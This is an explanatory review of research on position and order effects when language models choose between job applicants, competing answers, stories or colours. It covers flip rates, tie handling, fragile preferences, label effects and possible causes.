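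The size of the effects is less informative than their direction because of how Yin and colleagues selected the résumés. They first showed each model three résumés at a time in all six orders, and kept a set only if each résumé won in at least one order. This ensured that the applicants were closely matched, but it also favoured résumés whose success depended on their slot. The effect would probably be smaller for a random pair of applicants. The selection doesn't explain why strong résumés did better in the first slot and weak ones in the second.

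The quality levels may also differ in length, since a résumé with little experience and few achievements is probably shorter. An experiment with short strong résumés and long weak ones would help to show whether quality or length matters.

### Gender and names in the same experiment

Yin and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a man and a woman in each pair, and the models chose the slot they had favoured in same-gender pairs almost as often. GPT-4o-mini chose it in 93.6% of same-gender pairs and 92.8% of mixed pairs. For Claude 3 Haiku, the share fell from 87.6% to 84.3%.

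The paper gives two figures for Llama 3 8B's mixed pairs, 72.3% in the main text and 86.5% in an appendix. The appendix figure agrees with the results for the separate levels, which average about 87%. The lower figure results from counting the second slot as favoured for Good résumés, although the model favoured the first. It is probably a mistake, and it makes the order effect look weaker than it was.

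The slot had a stronger effect than gender, with one clear exception. Among the Best résumés, Claude 3 Haiku chose a woman shown first 75.8% of the time but a man shown first 33.6% of the time, and the woman was more likely to be chosen in either slot. Even where the slot had the stronger effect, most of the applicants chosen from the less favored slot were women.

A strong order effect can also hide a model's other preferences. For the Weak résumés, the models chose the second applicant almost every time. The woman came second in half of the prompts, so women won 50% or 51% of the verdicts from each model. Someone who audited only the winners' gender would have seen an even split and missed that the models were barely using the résumés.

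The same caution applies to preferences for particular names. The researchers used common first and last names they considered typical of white Americans, to avoid known effects of race and ethnicity. When two applicants were named Christopher Taylor and Andrew Harris, Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor in 82 of 128 trials. In choices among three applicants, it picked some names as few as 8 times and others as many as 62, whereas equal treatment would give 32 each. The researchers also swapped the names while keeping the address, email host and other details fixed, to check that the name itself was responsible.

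GPT-4o-mini chose each name between 26 and 38 times in those three-way choices, which Yin and colleagues read as little or no name bias. But these counts are weak evidence that the model has no preference between names, because it came close to always choosing the same slot. The design puts each name in every slot equally often, so a model that always chose the same slot would pick every name exactly 32 times. In choices between two applicants, the researchers did find a small preference among the male names.

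### Shortlists of three

Yin and colleagues showed models each shortlist of three résumés in all six possible orders, for a total of 960 choices per model. If order didn't matter, a model would choose the first, middle and last résumés a third of the time each.

Given three applicants with the best résumés, GPT-4o-mini chose the first 90% of the time. At the next three levels of résumé quality, it chose the middle applicant 86%, 92% and 82% of the time, which the researchers call a centrality bias. At the lowest level, it chose the last applicant only 15% of the time, although it had always chosen the second when comparing two weak applicants. An employer therefore couldn't predict from the model's choices between two applicants which position it would favour among three.

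The researchers report centrality in Claude 3 Haiku too, but the résumé evidence for it is limited. The middle applicant won most often only at the second-highest quality level, with 47% of choices, and this result narrowly missed statistical significance. For weaker résumés, Claude 3 Haiku favoured the last applicant, who won 74% of choices at the lowest level. Llama 3 8B usually favoured the first applicant when the résumés were strong and the last when they were weak. The evidence that models prefer the middle of a shortlist comes mainly from GPT-4o-mini.

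Rozado also cites Puutio and Lin (2025), who found that ChatGPT favoured the first résumé it processed. This agrees with Rozado's own results and with those of Yin and colleagues for strong applicants, but not with their results for weak ones. It is therefore not safe to assume that being first on a shortlist always helps an applicant.

### How far the results apply to real hiring

Language models wrote the applicants' documents in both of Rozado's studies and in Yin and colleagues' study. Rozado acknowledges that real CVs vary more in format and contain informal signals that synthetic ones may lack. This variety could give a model more grounds for preferring one applicant and so reduce the influence of order, but it could also introduce other irrelevant differences. Tests on synthetic CVs can't establish which effect would be larger. Rozado suggests repeating the experiments with real CVs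 from public datasets or anonymised applications.

The applicants were also closely matched, which makes order effects easier to find. Yin and colleagues note that researchers studying order often choose similar options on purpose. The model with β gives a rough idea of how much smaller Rozado's average effect might be for unequal applicants. A β of 0.55 produces his 27-point difference when two applicants are equal. If one would win 88% of the time without any order effect, the same β produces a difference of only 12 points.

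That calculation assumes that the slot has the same value for all applicants, but Yin and colleagues found that its value changed sign between strong and weak résumés. It is still reasonable to expect a clearly better applicant to win more consistently. Most rejected applicants are probably not close in quality to the person who gets the job, so the flip rates in these experiments shouldn't be applied to a whole pool of applications. They are more relevant to the last few finalists.

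Rozado regards most of the effects he measured, including those of gender and pronouns, as very small to moderate, and expects them to have limited impact on an individual case. That seems too reassuring about the effect of order, because an average difference of 27 points between being listed first and being listed second is large for someone who has reached the final two. He adds that even small biases can accumulate over many decisions. This would be a particular problem if an employer always listed applicants alphabetically or by date of application, because the same kinds of people would benefit each time.

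Another limitation is that these studies used older models. Rozado first published the hiring results in May 2025, and the documents for his second study came from models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from the first half of 2025. The three models that chose between résumés for Yin and colleagues are older and smaller. The researchers also found an order effect in Claude 4 Sonnet, a more capable model, but they tested it only on choices between colours. GPT-5.4 strongly preferred the first of two similar stories, so order effects persist in some 2026 models, but this result doesn't measure how large they are for job applicants.

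None of these studies tested a hiring product in use. Rozado questions companies' claims of bias-free CV analysis because of his results, but he used his own prompts to test the kind of model behind such products. A commercial system may score applicants one at a time, show each pair in both orders or leave the final choice to a recruiter, and each of these would change how much an applicant's position matters. To measure the effect on actual applicants, researchers would need to know how such a system orders them and be able to run the same applications through it in a different order.

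## Order effects when the candidates are competing answers

Much of the research on order effects has a language model judge answers instead of applicants. Two papers from 2023 made the effect known. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a judge kept its verdict after the answers were swapped, and counted a pair as a tie when the two orders produced different winners. Their template tells the judge to ignore the order. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, reported that a judge's two verdicts conflicted more often when the answers had similar scores. *Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), put the flip rates in earlier work at 25% to 50%. Results since then range from about 2% to 88%, even though several studies share some models and questions.

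### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues collected over 150,000 verdicts, mostly from 15 judges on two sets of tasks. For MT-Bench, they took the answers of 30 chatbots to 80 questions and compared each with an answer from Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. For DevBench, they compared software designs by ten models with designs by people, using 14 criteria such as practicability and complexity. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, giving 7,040 verdicts across the two sets.

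The table shows some of their results, including one model from an additional test in an appendix. "Same winner" is the share of pairs with the same outcome in both orders. The lean is their preference fairness score, which is positive when the model favors the second slot and negative when it favors the first.

| Judge | MT-Bench, same winner | MT-Bench, lean | DevBench, same winner | DevBench, lean |
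|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.01 | 76% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 0.05 | 12% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| o1-mini | 76% | −0.04 | 84% | −0.07 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 0.18 | 23% | 0.75 |

Llama 4 Scout is nearly as consistent as GPT-4 on the chatbot questions in MT-Bench. On software designs, it changed its verdict in 88% of pairs when the order was swapped, and its lean of 0.88 means that it almost always chose the second design in those pairs. A developer who had tested it only on MT-Bench would have missed this. GPT-4o, by contrast, leaned towards the first slot by the same amount on both benchmarks.

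Shi and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts consistency from the judge, the answering model, the task, the lengths of the texts and the difference in quality between the answers. They then removed one variable at a time and measured how much this worsened a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables. Removing the judge's identity worsened the score by 1,524 points, removing the quality gap by 667 and removing the task by only 51. For the direction of the lean, the judge again mattered most (1,462 points), but the task (286) mattered slightly more than the quality gap (230).

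Length had very little influence on either, so it is less likely to explain the reversal that Yin and colleagues saw between strong and weak résumés, although a résumé is a different kind of text from a chatbot's answer.

For every judge, consistency rose as the quality gap widened. This result needs some care, because Shi and colleagues did not rate the answers independently. They defined the gap as how far each chatbot's win rate against the baseline was from 50%, counting a tie or a pair of contradictory verdicts as half a win.

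Part of that relationship follows from the definition. If a judge contradicts itself on 40% of pairs, those pairs count as half wins, so the chatbot's win rate can't exceed 80% and the gap can't exceed 30 points. A gap of 40 points requires the judge to be consistent on at least 80% of pairs. But a small gap doesn't require inconsistency, since a judge could reliably prefer the chatbot on half the questions and the baseline on the other half. The earlier result from Wang and colleagues also supports the idea that close pairs flip more often.

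On more than half of the MT-Bench comparisons, at least 12 of the 15 judges gave the same verdict. According to Shi and colleagues, when the judges split, the answering models had similar win rates and most judges were sensitive to order. However, two judges with the same overall consistency often disagreed about particular comparisons, so a flip by one judge doesn't imply that another would flip on the same pair.

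The effect also appeared when a prompt contained three answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same winner in all three orders 67% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 34% of the time, compared with 70% for pairs. Some decline is unsurprising because the same answer now has to win three times.

### Two versions of one story

Lech Mazur (@LechMazur), who runs public tests independently of the model companies, announced a benchmark in April 2026 that is at the other extreme from comparisons between strong and weak chatbots, because both stories in each pair are light edits of the same original. According to *Ingest*, a set of published notes on the benchmark, 27 judges saw 193 such pairs in both orders, rated the stories and named a winner. On average, they chose the first story 63.3% of the time. Among pairs with a clear winner in both orders, the median judge picked a different story when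 the order was reversed 45% of the time.

That average is almost the same as Rozado's 63.5% for job applicants. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the two experiments used different models and very different texts, but it means that a first-slot advantage of about 27 points also occurs outside hiring.

The flip rates are harder to interpret. A judge that ignores order is expected to flip on at most 50% of pairs, which is the rate it would reach by tossing a fair coin each time. The median of 45% is therefore compatible with a lot of guessing between stories that barely differ, but GPT-5.4's 66% is too high for guessing alone to explain.

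Each judge saw only 193 pairs, so a flip rate of 45% has a margin of error of about seven points. The test is good at exposing a preference for a slot because the answers in each pair differ so little, but for the same reason its flip rates are a poor estimate for answers that differ substantially.

### Twenty-one judges in spring 2026

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026, all at temperature 0. They used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons that human experts had also judged, and JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, with the correct answer in each pair labeled.

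Norman and colleagues measure position bias by how far the share of verdicts for answer A, over both orders, lies from 50%. On MT-Bench, it was below 5 percentage points for 12 judges and between 5 and 10 for seven. The other two were Gemini 2.5 Flash at 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B at 19.2, both of which they class as widely deployed. These two also had the most repeatable verdicts of the 17 judges tested for repeatability, with scores of 0.988 and 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs.

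This combination, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, is easy to explain. Repeatability measures noise, and a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdicts on every run. The warning is still useful, because a developer who reruns the same prompts and gets the same verdicts may conclude that the judge is reliable.

For nine of the 17 judges with both figures, the reported position bias is too large for the flip rate if every verdict names a winner. In that case, the first-shown pick rate can't be further from 50% than half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs, so its position bias should be at most about 9.5 points, but the reported figure is 19.2.

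Ties are the likely reason, since MT-Bench judges may declare one. If ties are counted in the total, a judge that has no preference for either slot and calls a tie in 10% of cases picks answer A only 45% of the time, which looks like a 5-point bias against it. Counting ties this way can also hide a real preference for the first slot.

The flip rates are therefore a better guide, and the study also provides what is needed to compare them with noise. It reports how often a single run matches the majority verdict of repeated runs. Two runs disagree at most about twice as often as one run departs from the majority, which gives an approximate upper limit for disagreement between runs in the same order:

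| Judge | MT-Bench, same order (at most) | MT-Bench, orders swapped | JudgeBench, same order (at most) | JudgeBench, orders swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 1% | 18.9% | 3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 12.7% | 12% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 12.2% | 10% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 11.4% | 7% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9% | 8.8% | 12% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 3.8% | 3% | 2.2% |
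| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 3.5% | 2% | 2.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdicts after the answers were swapped about as often as it might have without a swap, so there is little sign of an order effect for that model in these data. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is close to this. For Qwen 3 8B, nearly all of the changes are due to order.

The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and 13 of the 17 judges flipped more often. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose the most, by 25 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B's more than tripled, from 7.7% to 25.3%. These two judges and Qwen 3 8B were also poor at identifying the correct answers, scoring about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 0.8. An easy choice for one judge may therefore be a close one for another. Two proofs may look equally good to a judge that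 can't follow them, while a judge that recognises the correct one can pick it in either position.

### Judges that favour the second answer

Norman and colleagues report only the size of each judge's bias, not its direction. In other studies, the bias often favours the second slot. All four Claude judges in Shi and colleagues' main test leaned towards the second slot on both benchmarks, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lean on MT-Bench was negligible. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku's lean of 0.75 corresponds to choosing the first-shown design about 12% of the time.

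Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated judge built to favour the first slot, and it recovered the bias. The three real judges they measured all favoured the second slot, one of them very strongly. An average over many judges, like Mazur's 63.3%, can therefore hide some that lean strongly the other way.

The direction of the order effect may depend on the material being compared as well as on the judge. Yin and colleagues found that when models compared job applicants, the favoured slot changed with the quality of the résumés, and the quality level at which it changed was different for each model. No one has established whether a similar reversal explains the difference between MT-Bench and DevBench. Testing this would require answers at several quality levels within each task, with each answer compared only with others at the same level.

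### Why the figures disagree

When the two candidates were swapped, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 66% of Mazur's story pairs and 11% of the MT-Bench pairs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, swapping changed the outcome for 20% of MT-Bench pairs in Shi and colleagues' test and 8% in Norman and colleagues' test. Since the judge was the same within each comparison, the gaps must come from differences between the tests.

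The most important cause is probably how close the candidates are. In the statistical model with a fixed first-slot bonus, a judge with a β of 0.67 flips on about 55% of pairs if the answers are equal, but on only 4% if one answer is better by 4. The bonus is the same in both cases, but the judge would appear to have a severe problem in a test with equal answers and almost none in a test with the unequal ones.

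Mazur's pairs are close in quality, but many MT-Bench pairs are not, since the answers come from models of very different strength. Two studies that both use MT-Bench may also include different proportions of close pairs. Shi and colleagues compared every chatbot with Vicuna-13B, a baseline they chose partly to produce a wide spread of quality gaps, while Norman and colleagues used the pairs that experts had judged.

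Whether the judge may declare a tie also matters, and so does what the researcher does with the ties. Suppose that two answers are equally good and that a judge, when it has to pick one, picks the first 80% of the time. Now allow ties, and suppose the judge declares one half the time, while favouring the first slot just as strongly when it does choose. It then names the first answer in 40% of its verdicts, the second in 10%, and neither in 50%. If every verdict is an independent draw, the results look like this:

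| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| First answer's share of clear verdicts | 80% |
| First answer's share of all verdicts | 40% |
| Opposite winners, among pairs with a clear winner in both orders | 68% |
| Opposite winners, among all pairs | 17% |
| Any change of verdict, including between a win and a tie | 67% |

All five figures describe the same judge. Mazur uses the third as its flip rate. A study that reported the fourth instead would make the judge look four times as consistent.

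Ties also complicate the comparison between Shi and colleagues' two benchmarks. The main text of their paper describes MT-Bench as a forced choice and DevBench as allowing ties, while an appendix gives the reverse. The appendix is more likely to be right, since Shi and colleagues kept the original prompts, and Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench template offers a tie.

Removing the tie option doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal how many pairs the person or model choosing would have called equal. In their simulation, after 1,000 comparisons, the error in estimating that number was still about ten times higher with forced choices than with ties allowed.

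Order effects also vary with prompt wording. Shi and colleagues used the benchmarks' own prompts, which ask the judge to give reasons. Norman and colleagues used a single template for every judge and caution that other wording could change the results. The developers of the pairwiseLLM package think a template can itself bias a model towards one slot, so they tested several and kept those that seemed robust across companies and reasoning settings. However, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 favoured opposite slots with one of the package's prompts. A template that is neutral for one judge may therefore not be for another.

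Randomness contributes too. Shi and colleagues measured repeatability at temperature 1, while Norman and colleagues used temperature 0. On MT-Bench, two identical runs of Llama 3.3 70B disagreed on about 8% of questions in the first study and at most 6% in the second. This difference is too small to explain why swapping the answers changed the verdict on 20% of pairs in one study and 8% in the other.

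Finally, the studies report their results on different scales. GPT-5.4's first-shown pick rate of 82% on the stories would be a position bias of 0.32 on Norman and colleagues' scale if there were no ties, and a preference fairness of about −0.65 on Shi and colleagues' scale. Rozado's 63.5% for job applicants would be a position bias of 0.135, which is higher than Norman and colleagues' figure for any judge except Qwen 3 8B. But his applicants were closely matched and many of the MT-Bench answers were not, so this doesn't mean that models judge applicants less fairly than answers.

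### Newer models and reasoning models

Norman and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison between generations, because the judges saw the same pairs with the same template. The ten newest judges, released between August 2025 and March 2026, flipped on an average of 12% of JudgeBench pairs, while the seven older ones averaged 24%. On MT-Bench, the averages were much closer, at 9% for the newer judges and 11% for the older ones. Newer judges therefore seem to have improved mainly on pairs where one answer is correct, perhaps because they are better at finding it.

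Individual models vary a lot around these averages. In the newest group, the flip rate on JudgeBench ranged from 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 23% for GLM-5. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7, from March 2026, flipped more than twice as often as GPT-4.1, which is almost a year older. In Shi and colleagues' results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more consistent on MT-Bench than Claude 3 Sonnet (82% against 59%), but GPT-4o was less consistent than the older GPT-4.

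The evidence on reasoning is weaker. Norman and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which can all reason at length before answering, would have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. We can learn little from this test about the effect of reasoning, though, because the researchers turned reasoning off or limited it to keep the judges comparable and to prevent long reasoning from cutting off the verdict.

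In studies that left reasoning on, there is no sign that it removes the order effect. On MT-Bench, o1-mini was exactly as consistent as GPT-4o, though some of o1-mini's inconsistency was noise. DeepSeek-R1 flipped exactly as often as GPT-4o on pairwiseLLM's student texts. GPT-5.4, with reasoning set to high, had the highest flip rate in Mazur's test.

These comparisons can't show whether reasoning reduces the effect, since each either involves different models or tests a single setting. A better experiment would run the same model with reasoning on and off, on the same pairs in both orders, and repeat each prompt to measure the noise. It would also need to use current models, because the judges in Norman and colleagues' study all came out by March 2026 and Mazur's figures date from April.

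## Tie-breaking, changed preferences and orders that carry information

When swapping two candidates changes the verdict, the model may have rated them equally and broken the tie by position. Yin and colleagues consider this relatively harmless and compare it to always guessing C on a multiple-choice test. But the model may also have rated one candidate higher and picked the other because of the order. Yin and colleagues call a preference that order can reverse in this way fragile. A flip rate counts both cases without distinguishing between them.

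### Robust, fragile and indifferent pairs

In Yin and colleagues' framework, a preference is robust if the same candidate wins in both orders. If the winner changes, the model either has a fragile preference or is indifferent. A swap test at temperature 0 can't show which, because the model gives nearly the same verdict each time it is run on the same order.

Sampling at a higher temperature can reveal a small preference that the order effect hides, and the researchers use made-up numbers to explain why. Suppose a model scores candidate X at 5 and candidate Y at 5.1, and being shown first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, X wins 5.2 to 5.1 when it comes first, and Y wins 5.3 to 5 when it comes first. The first candidate wins both times, so the verdicts don't show Y's small advantage.

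Suppose that temperature 1 adds random noise to the first candidate's value, spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4. When X comes first, it wins if the noise is above −0.1, which happens 62.5% of the time. When Y comes first, it wins if the noise is above −0.3, which happens 87.5% of the time. Averaged over the two orders, Y wins 62.5% of the comparisons and X wins 37.5%, which reveals the hidden preference for Y.

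If both candidates were worth 5, each would win 75% of the time when shown first and 25% when shown second, or half the comparisons overall. The first-shown candidate is also picked 75% of the time when the model prefers Y, so the candidates' overall win rates can distinguish a fragile preference from indifference, but the first-shown pick rate can't.

A slot can reverse a preference only if the preference is smaller than the slot's advantage. If Y were worth 5.3, it would win in both orders at temperature 0. Yin and colleagues use these values to build intuition and don't claim that language models have stable values like these.

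### Colours for a child's room

Yin and colleagues applied the method to wall colours. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B which of two colours was better for a child's room. The models had proposed the colours themselves, in four quality levels called Ideal, Fair, Plain and Harsh. For each model and level, the researchers chose a pair in which neither colour won consistently, so the experiment excluded strong preferences.

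At temperature 0, every model chose the same slot at least 98% of the time within each level. At temperature 1, the researchers ran 100 comparisons per pair to measure the order effect, then added 500 more to look for a preference between the colours. The table shows how often the first slot won in the initial 100 comparisons, and how often the more popular colour won in all 600:

| Level | GPT-4o-mini, first slot | GPT-4o-mini, popular colour | Claude 3 Haiku, first slot | Claude 3 Haiku, popular colour | Llama 3 8B, first slot | Llama 3 8B, popular colour |
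|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 98% | 53% | 73% | 54% | 72% | 53% |
| Fair | 89% | 56% | 15% | 51% | 86% | 54% |
| Plain | 31% | 55% | 20% | 64% | 60% | 52% |
| Harsh | 21% | 56% | 15% | 61% | 16% | 65% |

A colour's position usually influenced the choice far more than the colour itself. As with job applicants, the models favoured the first of two good options and the second of two bad ones. But in eight of the 12 pairs, Yin and colleagues found a statistically significant preference for one colour, which the effect of position had hidden at temperature 0. Three were very clear, with Claude 3 Haiku favouring Pale Linen over Oyster and Black over Hot Pink, and Llama 3 8B favouring Hot Pink over Burgundy.

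The figure of eight is slightly high, because the published significance levels match a one-sided test, which is only appropriate if the experimenter knows beforehand which colour should win. With a two-sided test, Llama 3 8B's preference in the Fair pair would miss the usual 5% threshold, leaving seven.

The other four pairs aren't necessarily ties either. If a model picks its favoured slot with frequency r, a colour can win at most 1.5 − r of the comparisons in a balanced design. For the Ideal pair, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever colour came first 98% of the time, so neither colour could win much more than 52%, and the more popular one won about that often. The sampled answers still varied too little to reveal a preference. In the remaining three pairs, the more popular colour could have won at least 65% of comparisons but won only 51% to 53%, which is better evidence that the model had little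 or no preference.

Yin and colleagues repeated the test with résumés, using two names that had produced little bias, and found a significant preference in five of 12 pairs. In the clearest case, Llama 3 8B chose one of two Mediocre résumés 66% of the time, nearly twice as often as the other. The main text gives the largest ratio as 1.5, which is lower than the table shows. Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant preference at any level. However, in the main experiment it always chose the second of two Weak résumés, which gives each résumé exactly half the wins whatever their merits.

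Reading a model's probabilities directly avoids the limits of sampling. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, did this for a version of GPT-3.5 by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that stood for each applicant. Suppose X wins with probability 99.9% in the first slot and 1% in the second. Its overall share is 50.5%, and 600 samples would almost certainly miss the difference from 50%. But the average of the two log-odds is about 1.16, so X would win about 76% of the time without the slot's influence. The version of GPT-4 they tested did not provide these probabilities, so they had to sample it.

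### Does the slot only settle ties?

Some researchers think order effects are mostly harmless. Their view relies on three claims: the order changes a verdict only when the model rates the candidates about equally, candidates the model rates equally are equally good, and it doesn't matter which of two equally good candidates wins.

A candidate's position matters most when the comparison is close, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also notes. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of value systems in language models, treats order effects as a way for a model to express indifference. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. The paper concludes that GPT-4o's preferences are coherent, and that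 it always picks A when forced to choose between options about which it has no strong opinion.

That interpretation is plausible, but the same answers would fit a weak preference that the slot can override. If one slot gives a fixed advantage, verdicts will flip with the order when the sum is close to what the car is worth to the model and stay the same when it is far from it. A better test would vary the sum in small steps and measure the probability of each answer. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and every sum in some range, its overall preference for the money would stay flat across that range. If it had a weak preference, its overall preference for the money would rise gradually with the sum.

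The slot can affect the choice even when the model does not rate the candidates equally. The colour and résumé results show that it can reverse preferences, although most of those were weak. A large enough slot advantage can also reverse strong preferences. Zhang and colleagues' most biased judge had a β of about −4.70 in the log-odds units used earlier. A candidate that would beat its rival 98% of the time without any order effect, a quality gap of about 4, would win only about a third of the time in that judge's unfavoured first slot.

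Adding a third option can make a robust preference depend on order. Yin and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini preferred Pale Coral to Emerald Green whichever came first. But when they showed it Emerald Green, Pale Coral and Beige, in that order, it consistently chose Emerald Green, although adding Beige shouldn't affect which of the other two colours is better.

When only one of two answers is correct, they are not equally good, even if the model rates them equally. Every JudgeBench pair contains one correct answer, and Qwen 3 8B changed its choice on more than a third of the pairs when their order was swapped. On each of those pairs, it picked the wrong answer in one of the two orders, even if it was only breaking a tie.

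Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, found something similar in long lists. They kept the wrong options fixed and moved the correct answer. With 80 options, Llama 3.1 8B was less likely to abandon the wrong option it had initially favoured if the correct answer came later.

Models may prefer one of two candidates who look equal on paper, so real ties may be less common than they appear. In one of Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring prompts, one nurse has three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, another has the reverse, and the prompt describes the two skills as equally important. For a few of the six jobs they tested, the models still clearly preferred one applicant after the researchers averaged over all the orders. The researchers suggest that the order of the qualifications within each description, which they did not control, may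 have mattered.

When two candidates are really tied, choosing by order doesn't lower the quality of the chosen candidate, but it can still be unfair. A coin toss would give two equal applicants the same chance at a job, whereas a model that always prefers the first slot will pick whichever applicant the employer happens to list first.

### Slot or label?

In the car example, the first option was always called "A", so GPT-4o may have favoured the letter rather than the position. If λ is the log-odds advantage of the label "A", a swap test with fixed labels measures β + λ. The slot bias and the label bias could also cancel out, and a swap test would then detect neither.

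To separate the effects of position (β) and label (λ), an experimenter can show each pair in four ways, varying which candidate comes first and which is labelled "A". Comparing prompts that differ only in position gives β, and comparing prompts that differ only in labels gives λ. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) applies this logic to multiple-choice questions. It treats each option's symbol and content as separate variables and tests a model's sensitivity to the symbols, the order and both together.

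Labels such as "A" and "B" can't explain some of the order effects already covered, because the prompts didn't use them. The colour prompts named two colours, and Rozado's main hiring experiment identified applicants by name. The preference for the first applicant in that experiment was about 0.55 in log-odds, roughly six times the 0.09 that corresponds to the 52.3% won by "Candidate A" in his later experiment. Rozado adds that "A" and "B" themselves suggest a sequence, and he recommends trying identifiers that don't.

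Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering in lists of up to 160 options, giving the options shown first the highest numbers. The models still favoured early options, so they weren't simply choosing low numbers. In a medical diagnosis task with 160 options, Llama 3.1 8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, although the correct answers were evenly distributed. These tests used lists rather than pairs, however, and a model that can compare two options well may fail with 160.

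The favoured slot may depend on how the question is asked, even when the slot matters more than the label. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured order and label effects separately in a study of how models change their answers. Changing which letter stood for which answer had no effect, and most order effects were small. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which had an order effect of 15.8 percentage points towards the first option when it restated its answer freely, but 23.3 points towards the last option in yes-or-no questions and 12.9 points towards the last in forced choices.

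### What may cause order effects inside the model

In most language models, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the model can use information about the first candidate when it processes the second, but not the other way round. The two slots can therefore have different effects, but this doesn't explain which slot a model will favour.

Much of the research on the causes of order effects concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews findings that models often pay disproportionate attention to the beginning and end of a long text, regardless of relevance. Some of this attention goes to attention sinks, which are initial tokens that receive a lot of attention even when they carry little meaning. Most of this work, though, tests whether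 a model can find information in a long text, which is a different task from choosing between two candidates.

Lin and colleagues checked whether attention predicted the models' choices from their lists. In a task with 80 options, Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini paid more attention to later options, yet both chose early options too often. Attention to early text therefore can't fully explain this bias. Lin and colleagues say their experiments describe patterns of behaviour and do not provide a full causal account.

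More direct support comes from models given two contradictory pieces of evidence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) takes a model's activations when it sees both pieces and compares them to a neutral reference based on its activations for each piece alone. The combined activations are closer to those for the first piece in every layer, which suggests that the bias arises well before the model chooses the words of its answer. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a classifier can use a judge's activations to predict whether its verdict will flip. But the result is about conflicting facts and may not apply to job applicants, and a pattern in the activations doesn't by itself show what caused it.

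Training data is another possible cause. Search systems often retrieve a list of passages and then have a language model rerank them. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) hypothesizes that bias in these models comes from their architecture, including a tendency to give early tokens too much attention, and from training on lists in which the relevant passages are mostly near the top. Rozado leaves open whether the preference for the first applicant comes from the text a model initially learns from, its later training or something else.

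According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), giving a model sample questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the labels can make its position bias worse, at least in models with fewer than a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). This complicates the explanation based on lopsided examples but doesn't disprove it, because examples in a prompt work differently from training data.

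The same paper finds that bias is generally more severe in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that larger size and longer reasoning reduce it considerably. But GPT-5.4 chose the first of two similar stories 82% of the time even with high reasoning. Perhaps reasoning helps a model identify a clearly better answer but not choose between two that are almost equally good, though the studies don't test this directly.

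None of these causes obviously explains why the favoured slot changes with the quality of the candidates, but Yin and colleagues' idea of an implicit standard might. Suppose the model scores the first candidate as w(q₁ − s) and the second as q₂ − s, where s is the standard and w is greater than 1. If both candidates have quality q, the first has an advantage of (w − 1)(q − s), so the extra weight helps it when both are above the standard and hurts it when both are below. This is only one way to write down their conjecture, and nobody has tested it.

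### When the order is a good reason

A non-merit cause changes the verdict but carries no information about how good either candidate is. The slot a candidate appears in is usually a non-merit cause, but there are exceptions.

Suppose an employer ranks two applicants by interview score and then gives them to a language model in that order. If the better applicant comes first 70% of the time, position is evidence about merit. Before reading the CVs, a judge who knew this would put the log-odds that the first applicant is better at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the CVs alone suggested a 60% chance that the second was better, the judge should subtract about 0.41, which leaves a probability of about 61% that the first is better. The best value of β here is 0.85, not zero.

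This calculation assumes that the interview score and the CVs are independent evidence. If the earlier ranking came from the same CVs, adding its full weight would count much of the evidence twice. An employer may also want the model's verdict as an independent second opinion to combine with the interview score themselves. A verdict that already reflects the interview order would then give the interview too much influence.

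Rerankers regularly receive passages that a search system has already sorted, so the order carries information. Favouring early passages can then be sensible, though a reranker that only repeats the original order adds nothing. Some of the agreement with the original order also comes from the software around the model, which often takes any passages the model left out of its ranking and adds them at the end in their original order.

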